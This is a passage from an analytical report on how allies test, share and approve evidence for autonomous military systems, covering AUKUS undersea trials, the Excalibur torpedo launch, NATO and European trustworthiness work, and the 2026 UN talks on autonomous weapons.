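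The trial tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to the network while under attack. This was an advance, because few of the trials described so far included an opponent. The Australian Department of Defence called the demonstration successful, but neither account gives the share of missions that the vehicles finished, or which attacks worked best. The organisers wanted to find and fix vulnerabilities, so they could reasonably have called the trial a success even if half the vehicles had failed to finish their missions.

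A few numbers would have made the result much more useful to an ally. Suppose the vehicles finished 38 of 40 missions without interference and 24 of 40 under navigation attack. The attack would have cut their success rate from 95 to 60 per cent. An ally would also need to know how strong the attack was. With a clear line of sight, the jamming power that reaches a vehicle is proportional to

*P*/*d*²

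where *P* is the jammer's power and *d* its distance. A 10-watt jammer one kilometre away therefore has the same effect as a 1,000-watt jammer ten kilometres away. If an enemy brought the larger jammer to within one kilometre, the vehicle would receive 100 times as much interference as in the trial, and the 24 successes would be no guide to what happened next. The partners have a good reason to keep such figures from the public, but each of them needs to see them.

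In December 2023, AUKUS defence ministers announced that resilient AI and autonomy technologies would enter national programmes during 2024, but it is unclear which systems received them. Because the vehicles at TORVICE were unarmed, the trial could show whether a launcher would reach its firing position, but not whether it would be right to fire.

### Common controls at sea

The UK government's *New undersea capability to strengthen AUKUS partnership* describes an early three-country trial off eastern Australia in 2023. The Australian support ship ADV Guidance carried a range of undersea equipment, and the British patrol ship HMS Tamar used divers and autonomous underwater vehicles to deal with mines and monitor pipelines and cables.

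Later work concentrated on making the equipment work together. Brooks (2024) reports in *OUSD R&E Hosts Event to Examine AUKUS Pillar II Autonomous Capabilities* that developers showed shared autonomy software, secure communications for uncrewed vehicles and a Common Control System at a Pentagon event in July 2024. The Pentagon planned to send some of this technology to Australia for Maritime Big Play, a series of joint exercises with autonomous marine systems. Shephard's *What capabilities are being tested under AUKUS Pillar II?* describes one round in Australia, where the partners tested technology from several companies.

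Barton reports in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy* that Royal Navy operators controlled the uncrewed submarine XV Excalibur during the exercise Talisman Sabre in August 2025. The submarine was in British waters and its command centre was in Australia, about 10,000 miles away, according to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel*. The trial is good evidence that the control link works, but weak evidence of how well the submarine makes its own decisions, because people were controlling it.

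### The undersea project of May 2026

On 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which covers payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles and the systems that support them. Payloads include sensors, navigation equipment and weapons. In its *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), the UK government promises shared standards, common control systems and joint operating concepts. Each country will start by developing its own payloads, with a different type of effect from its partners', and all three will be able to fit them to their vehicles. They will develop later payloads jointly. The UK government expects the first payloads to be in service by 2027, according to *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*, but Baird Maritime calls this "a big if".

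The countries are sharing payloads but not vehicles, and each is already working on its own vehicles. A sonar tested on a British hull may therefore go to sea on an Australian one that vibrates more or travels higher above the seabed. Shared standards can set plug shapes, voltages and message formats. The fact sheet does not specify whether they will also cover how to test a payload's autonomous functions, or how often those functions may fail.

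### A torpedo from an uncrewed submarine

Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in north-west Scotland on 13 September 2026. Szondy (2026) notes in *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* that it was an exercise torpedo. Officials had approved the work, Project Broadsword, only seven months earlier. Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, and the Mk 48 is too long for its payload bay, so engineers mounted the weapon in a cradle under the hull. They also installed a special system to fire and control it, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

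The US Navy said the launch "validated the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of an American weapon on an allied vessel, according to Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026). This is a fair but limited claim, meaning that the cradle held, signals reached the torpedo, and it launched. Engineers can often test such connections almost completely. For example, if the submarine and the torpedo exchange 20 kinds of message in six operating modes, there are only 120 combinations to test.

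Finding a hostile submarine, telling it from a friendly one and deciding whether to fire are much harder to test than the launch, because the sea, the other vessel and its crew can all vary. The US Navy's claims about the launch don't cover these tasks, and Military Times calls the test a proof of concept. A follow-on effort, Project Cutlass, will use the Dive-XL vehicle from the American company Anduril to examine command and control and how navies might use such weapons.

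Carrying a torpedo could even weaken older evidence about Excalibur. The submarine weighs about 19 tonnes and the Mk 48 about 1.7, so the torpedo added an external load of about 9 per cent of the submarine's weight, which would change its drag and balance. If engineers had measured how quickly Excalibur could turn away from an obstacle with nothing under the hull, they would need to repeat the measurement with the torpedo attached, and perhaps again just after launch.

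### October off California, and a December report

The largest of these events was probably Maritime Big Play Pacific, which the US Navy scheduled for 5 to 25 October 2026 off Southern California. The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* reports live-fire scenarios for strikes, undersea warfare and resupplying forces under threat. Britain led the anti-submarine part with 13 uncrewed surface vehicles, four underwater gliders and two targets, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. The ministry also announced that Britain would lead work on three payloads for the signature project: a high-resolution sonar, a sensor to detect submarines, and a device to produce unspecified "underwater effects".

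Gerry Tighe, who leads the exercises for the United States, said the partners had removed technical barriers to using these systems in real operations. The US Navy did not identify the technologies or announce when it would share results. The British account does not state how often the vehicles found the two targets. Even a report that they found both would mean little without the number of false alarms, since a sensor that raised the alarm at every object it detected would also find both.

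Bryce Barros, a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), warned in December that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment into users' hands. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), he proposes that the partners start from a shared operational problem, check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could solve it, and experiment only on what remains. He would judge Pillar II by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first fielding, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

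These two measures can conflict, because the easiest way to field something sooner is to test it less. But agreed requirements would help all three countries use the same trial. If they decide before the trial how many submarines a sensor may miss, they are less likely to argue about whether it passed.

### What an ally needs before it can reuse a result

Suppose Britain develops a sonar payload with software that looks for suspicious objects beside seabed cables. Australia wants it because 15 cables carry almost all of the country's internet traffic, according to Baird Maritime. Britain tells Australia that the software found 196 of 200 dummy objects in trials. Australian engineers would need to know much more before they could rely on that figure.

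| What they need | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Software version | An update since the trial may have changed how the software treats shadows |
| Operating conditions | The dummies may have lain mostly on sand, while Australian cables cross mud |
| Threats tested | The British team may have laid the dummies in plain view, while a saboteur would hide a real device |
| Raw data | A single percentage cannot show where the misses occurred |
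| Acceptance limits | Britain may tolerate more misses than Australia does |
| Permission to share | The people who approve the payload may not be allowed to use the evidence |

Versions of a weapon are easy to confuse, even for one as familiar as the Mk 48 torpedo. Shephard identifies the torpedo that Excalibur launched as a Mod 4. The UK Ministry of Defence calls it a "US-Australian" weapon, which would fit the later Mod 7 better, because the two countries developed that version together. NAVSEA's *U.S. and Australian Navies Celebrate 20th Anniversary of Heavyweight Torpedo Armaments Cooperation* (2023) describes the anniversary of the memorandum under which they cooperate on torpedoes. The navies surely know which version they fired, but other readers could not identify it from a test report that said only "Mk 48".

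If Australia receives a newer version of the sonar software, raw data would let its engineers run both versions on the recordings from the British trial and compare the results. This works for software that only labels images, but less well for software that also steers. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording can't show what the sonar would have detected on that course.

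Raw data would also let the engineers adjust for Australian conditions. Perhaps 160 of the dummies lay on sand, where the software missed one, and 40 on mud, where it missed three. The miss rates are then 0.6 per cent on sand and 7.5 per cent on mud. Along a cable route that is four-fifths mud, the expected rate is

0.2 × 0.6% + 0.8 × 7.5%

or about 6 per cent, three times the 2 per cent in the British summary. Even this estimate is rough. With only 40 dummies on mud, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

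The two countries might also disagree about a result they both understood. As with the mine hunter's dummies, four misses in 200 rule out only a miss rate above about 4.5 per cent. Britain could accept the payload if its limit were 5 per cent, but Australia would have to reject the same evidence if its limit were 3 per cent. Meeting the Australian limit with the same 2 per cent miss rate would take a little over 800 dummies.

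Permission to share has become easier to get in some respects. The US Department of Defense reports that the United States has created an export-licence exemption for Australia and Britain. MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security* records a 2023 commitment to streamline trade controls and the sharing of information, and the Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* shows that ministers supported wider licence-free trade in May 2026. But a licence exemption doesn't oblige a company to hand over its sonar images. Australia should settle access to the data before it agrees to buy the payload, and make sure that both its engineers and its independent testers may use the data.

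The Business Council of Australia has proposed an AI test-and-evaluation "sandpit" as a Pillar II project. If the three countries ran one together, they could test each new software version on the same recordings under the same rules. The sandpit would be less useful for finding out how a strong current affects a vehicle.

### When the sensor or the orders change

Suppose Australia takes only the British software and connects it to its own sonar. The British sonar shows details down to 5 centimetres, so an object 50 centimetres square fills 100 pixels. If the Australian sonar shows details only down to 10 centimetres, the same object fills 25. The software might still recognise it, but the 196 successes are no longer evidence that it will. Australian engineers could reduce the British recordings to the lower resolution and rerun them as a quick check. They would still need trials at sea,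 because two sonars can also differ in noise, shadows and blind spots.

Different rules of engagement can invalidate a result even when the hardware and software are identical. Imagine an armed underwater vehicle that wrongly labels 2 per cent of friendly submarines as hostile. In the trial, an operator has to approve every shot and wrongly approves one in ten of the shots at friendly submarines. The chance that the vehicle attacks a friendly submarine it encounters is

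0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 2 in 1,000. An ally then adopts the vehicle but lets it fire by itself in a declared war zone if it loses contact with the operator. Whenever contact is lost, the chance rises to 20 in 1,000. An officer who quoted the trial's result would be understating the danger tenfold, although the software had not changed at all.

This matters especially under water, where radio waves barely travel and losing contact is normal. Baird Maritime expects Australia to use weapons from underwater vehicles only under human control, which would require resilient communications. If another country made a different choice, Australia could still reuse that country's evidence about how well the software labels submarines, but not its figure for wrongful attacks.

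### Recognising evidence and recognising approval

A country can accept an ally's test results and still decide for itself whether to use the equipment. It could go further and accept the ally's approval too, but the case for doing that is much weaker.

Repeating every test in three countries wastes time and test ranges, and it leaves each country with less evidence than it could have. If each runs 299 trials without a failure and keeps the results to itself, each can rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. If they pool all 897, they can rule out a rate of about 0.33 per cent. They could learn more by dividing up the conditions, with one country testing in cold water, another in tropical harbours and the third against a determined opponent. This depends on all three using the same software version and recording the conditions in the same way.

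Shared approval would save more time, which matters with a deadline in 2027, but each country must still carry out its own legal weapons review. The three countries may also accept different risks to civilians or to their own crews, and a government whose companies hope to sell a payload has an interest in approving it. The most serious problem is that a fault missed by one country's reviewers would enter all three fleets, and an enemy who discovered it could use it against all of them.

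Civil aviation regulators in many countries rely on one another's work when they certify aircraft, because repeating it all would be very expensive. But after two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, European regulators carried out their own review of the changes to the aircraft before they let it fly again. Countries can likewise rely on an ally's test evidence in part, and how much they rely on it can reasonably depend on what has gone wrong.

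For the undersea project, the countries could probably accept each other's tests of plugs, power and messages with little more than a check that the versions match. They should treat each other's results for learned software as a starting point and add trials in their own waters. The country that gives the order should decide when a vehicle may use force.

Separate approval risks becoming a formality, with officials in one capital signing because those in another already have. A small set of local trials would make this harder. If 29 Australian trials all succeeded, they would rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent, so a set this size is large enough to detect a payload that worked in Scotland but fails badly in Darwin. But if the failure rate had risen only from 1 to 3 per cent, all 29 trials would still succeed about four times in ten.

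## NATO, European and wider international work

NATO's 32 members have different equipment, laws and budgets, so agreeing on what a test report should contain is harder for them than for the three AUKUS countries, but also more useful. Because agreement is harder, much of the alliance's public work on trusted autonomy consists of research reports and general principles.

### NATO's research task groups

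NATO's science organisation works much as TTCP does. Countries with a common interest send specialists to a research task group, which typically lasts about three years. Each country pays for its own work, and the members compare results and write a joint technical report. Countries do not have to follow the report when buying equipment, but engineers in a small country can learn from experiments that their country could not afford to run.

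One group studied supervisory control, in which one person directs several vehicles that work out the details themselves. Several NATO countries were already using uncrewed vehicles and trying to make them more autonomous, but Draper and van Breda (2012) complain in the introduction to the group's report that there is little information on how to combine that autonomy with human decisions. The group worked from 2008 to 2011, and its members gave fifteen demonstrations. Mark Draper later helped to develop IMPACT, the American control station that the TTCP countries extended for the 2018 trials at Jervis Bay. NATO held a symposium on human-autonomy teaming the same year.

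Demonstrations can show which ideas deserve more work, but they can show which idea works best only if they all use the same task and scoring. Competitions come closer to this. In the final round of NATO's third SAPIENCE competition, four university teams from Britain, Austria, the United States and the Netherlands competed with groups of cooperating drones, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO tests autonomous drones without GPS*. But a ranking only shows who did best on the day, so an air force that wanted to buy the winning software would still need to know how often it loses a drone.

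### A certification standard due in 2023

NATO's AI strategy commits the allies to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The alliance set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice and give allies a forum for discussing them (NATO, 2022).

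In February 2023 the board began work on a "user-friendly" certification standard for companies and institutions, which was to include quality controls and be ready by the end of that year (NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023)). It is unclear whether the board finished the standard or whether anyone has used it to certify a system. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides by a NATO adviser (Nguyen, 2024), lists several other policies from those years, including a 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan.

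A standard can be used to certify a product or the way its developers work. A product certificate for the patrol vehicle might state that version 3.2 of its software stopped for a person in all 299 trials on dry roads by day. A certificate for the developers might state only that they keep separate test data and record every fault. NATO's standard was also to cover data projects, which can't be tested in road trials, so it would probably have focused on how developers work.

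Such a certificate could still save a small ally's officials from having to inspect the company's procedures themselves, but it would give them little evidence of whether the vehicle can detect people against a low sun.

### Turning trustworthiness into measurements

The European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation among the EU's defence ministries, has tried to make trustworthiness measurable. Its main document on the subject is the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The ministries approved it in December 2024, according to a contributor's record of the paper, and the agency published it the following May.

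One annex to the European Defence Agency's paper defines properties such as testability and suggests ways to measure them. For one property, it recommends measuring delays, errors and deviations, introducing errors deliberately, and simulating attacks. Another annex describes military uses of AI and marks the text with codes for the requirements that apply. In one tactical example, the codes mark the operator's need to see the system's status clearly so that he understands the decisions he has to take.

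A project team could use the same approach for the patrol vehicle. It would start with a short story in which a guard receives an alarm at night and has to decide whether to send the vehicle. The story shows that the guard needs to know if a camera has failed. The team would then require the display to report a failed camera, and test this by disconnecting cameras during trials and timing how long the warning takes to appear.

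The team still has to decide how much delay is too much. If the warning takes two seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 20 metres before the guard learns that the vehicle cannot see. That might be acceptable on an empty stretch of fence but not beside the main gate. The paper's advice to "measure delays" is useful because every country would collect the same kind of number, but each could set a different limit and still say it had followed the paper.

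Common test ranges and methods would make the numbers easier to compare. In the same month as the white paper, the European Defence Agency published a factsheet on a defence test and evaluation strategy for 2025 to 2035. The agency published a briefing in December 2025 on an experiment in which autonomous systems handled military logistics.

### Two partnerships led by the Pentagon

The AI Partnership for Defense is mainly a forum for policy. The Pentagon started it in 2020 with officials from 13 countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Israel. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined later. Members discuss ethics, data and how to prepare their forces for AI, and the partnership's best-known outputs are joint statements. These may help allies use the same vocabulary, but they don't provide evidence from testing.

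The 2024 agreement among DARPA and the British and Canadian defence laboratories aims to reduce duplicated research. Its early work included CASTLE, a programme that trains software agents to defend computer networks. Researchers can measure an agent's success by attacking a copy of a network thousands of times. Those results would carry over poorly to the patrol vehicle, because a simulated road, unlike many simulated networks, is not close to the real thing.

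### Political promises about testing

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI and autonomy in February 2023, during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They undertake to carry out legal reviews and to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features still work. For example, a state that retrained its patrol vehicle on wet roads should confirm that it still stops for people.

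The declaration isn't legally binding and sets no error rates. The REAIM summits haven't produced binding rules either. The second, in Seoul in 2024, ended with a "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries endorsed but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China declined.

### What the UN draft asked for

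Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most notably used this rule to stop treaty negotiations.

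In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), contains measures that engineers and lawyers would recognise. The table applies some of them to the armed patrol vehicle.

| Measure in the draft | What it could mean for the vehicle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
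| Legal review | Lawyers check where it may lawfully fire | How much evidence they need |
| Review of changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects | Retraining the software that recognises people may need a new review | How large a change is significant |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | Engineers simulate a crowd at the gate | How many trials, and how many errors |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | The gun locks after a set number of engagements | The limits themselves |
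| Timely deactivation | A guard can switch it off | How quickly it must stop |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention | It cannot extend its own patrol area | Which changes are minor |

The limit on engagements may be the easiest of these to enforce, because a simple monitor can count them. If each engagement has an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong person, the chance of at least one such mistake in *n* engagements is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for five engagements and nearly 40 per cent for fifty. The limit also helps if the tests were wrong. If the vehicle mistakes every farm worker in a new uniform for a raider, it can make at most five such mistakes before the gun locks.

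Other measures depend heavily on judgment. Suppose an update raises the share of farm workers whom the vehicle wrongly labels as raiders from 1 to 1.5 per cent. At a gate that 500 workers pass each day, the average number of wrong labels would rise from five to 7.5 a day. One government might call that significant and order a new review, while another might consider the change too small to need one.

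### The words that disappeared

The experts' draft report changed considerably before they adopted the final version in the early hours of 5 September 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation that January noticed that references to predictability, traceability and reliability were missing. A later draft included them again. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Peru praised these references in the last week of talks, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing. Norway supported the package but called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned against weakening it further.

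The final report omits all four. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report also drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and refers only to the law of war rather than to all international law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility, including on the exercise of human judgment.

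Some delegations had a practical concern about the missing words. According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text would require. The question was fair, since no single error rate would suit every weapon. But the experts could have required each state to set and justify its own standard for each use.

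Traceability may be the greater loss. If the armed vehicle shoots a farm worker, investigators need a record of what its camera captured, how the software labelled the person and who authorised the mission. Without one, they may not be able to tell a software fault from a commander's mistake. States can still require such records in their own rules, as the draft American legislation would.

The report's measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand how these weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, as the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It is hard to see how a government could meet that requirement for the armed vehicle without testing it. A careful government will probably run much the same tests as before, but the less specific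 wording makes it harder to hold a careless one to account.

### Which weapons the text describes

On the last day of talks, in den Bosch also put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. An armed vehicle that can identify, select and attack targets by itself would therefore count even if the guards rarely used that mode.

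Under the UN text, a system does not count as an autonomous weapon merely because it attacks a "specific group of targets", if the people planning the attack chose the group. The American directive distinguishes between a chosen group and a whole class of targets in almost the same way, which should make it easier for the Pentagon to apply the UN text to its own weapons.

Turkey joined the consensus but recorded several reservations. It reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties a state already has, and says each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations. On this reading, the report does not extend duties to review weapons to states that lack them. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

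### The decision of November 2026

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states supported negotiating binding rules by then, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55 per cent). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. New Zealand has therefore kept pressing for international rules since at least Twyford's time as minister, although the proposal did not settle what those rules would ban.

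On 21 November the conference agreed instead to spend two more years working on an agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding.

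Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Both descriptions are reasonable. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an agreement and now have to produce the agreement itself. But they still need consensus, and the states that removed the words on reliability can object again.

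Supporters of a treaty have far more votes in the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees supported a call to negotiate an instrument. A treaty that began there could move faster, but it would bind only the states that joined, and some of the countries building these weapons would probably stay out.

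### Russian and Chinese positions

Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution. In September 2026 Russia's delegation told the United Nations meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law of war. It called human control important, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods.

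This leaves other countries with little to check, since "human control" could mean anything from approving every shot to leaving an armed vehicle running unattended overnight. Tests could support or refute Russia's claim about compliance with the law, for example by comparing how often the vehicle and ordinary soldiers fire at farm workers in the same exercise, but the Russian statement cites no such comparison.

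China has been more open to new rules. At the same meeting it supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention, and asked for a mandate that all sides could accept. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, it had listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

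If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, very few would qualify. The armed vehicle would not qualify if its designers added a stop button. Testers could check the button by pressing it 299 times while the vehicle was tracking a dummy, then repeating the trials with the vehicle's radio jammed, since a guard cannot stop a vehicle that never receives the signal. It is much harder to test whether learning "exceeds human expectations", because the result depends on what somebody expected.

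These diplomatic positions show little about what Russian or Chinese engineers do. A country might support or oppose a treaty however well or badly it tests its weapons. Judging either country's practice would require its test standards, acceptance rules and trial results, some of which armed forces everywhere have reasons to keep secret.

### Checking a machine and checking a government

In arms control, "verification" usually means checking that a state keeps its promises, not that a machine meets its specification. Neither guarantees the other. A government could keep its promise to test the armed vehicle, find that it often shoots the wrong people, and field it anyway. It is also possible for a government that has signed no agreement to field a vehicle that works very well.

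| Document | Status | What it asks states or developers to do | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's six principles | Political commitment by the allies | Make AI reliable, traceable and controllable, among other things | How to measure these qualities |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Guidance that EU defence ministries approved | Define and measure trustworthiness | Pass marks for a particular system |
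| Political declaration of 2023 | Voluntary | Review weapons legally and test AI throughout its life | Who checks that a state has done so |
| UN experts' report of 2026 | Non-binding | Keep human control and judgment, and understand a weapon's likely effects | What evidence is enough |

Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but they could not tell by looking at an armed vehicle whether it chooses its own targets. A software update might allow a vehicle that had needed a guard's approval for every shot to fire without any approval. A demonstration would not settle the question either, because the owners could load a more cautious version of the software before the inspectors arrived.

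Access to the software would help, though Turkey's objection suggests it would be unwelcome. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the vehicles on patrol were running the code they had examined. A partial solution is to record a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short number calculated from the whole program that almost certainly changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprints of the software in randomly chosen vehicles, without taking the code away. They would need to trust the device that reads the fingerprints, and the owners could still load different software after the inspectors left.

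The December 2025 draft was more modest. It encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy, and required them to have effective ways of investigating possible violations of the law of war. A state could therefore publish how it reviews an armed vehicle without revealing how the vehicle works. Australia has already done something similar with its papers and workshops on legal reviews.
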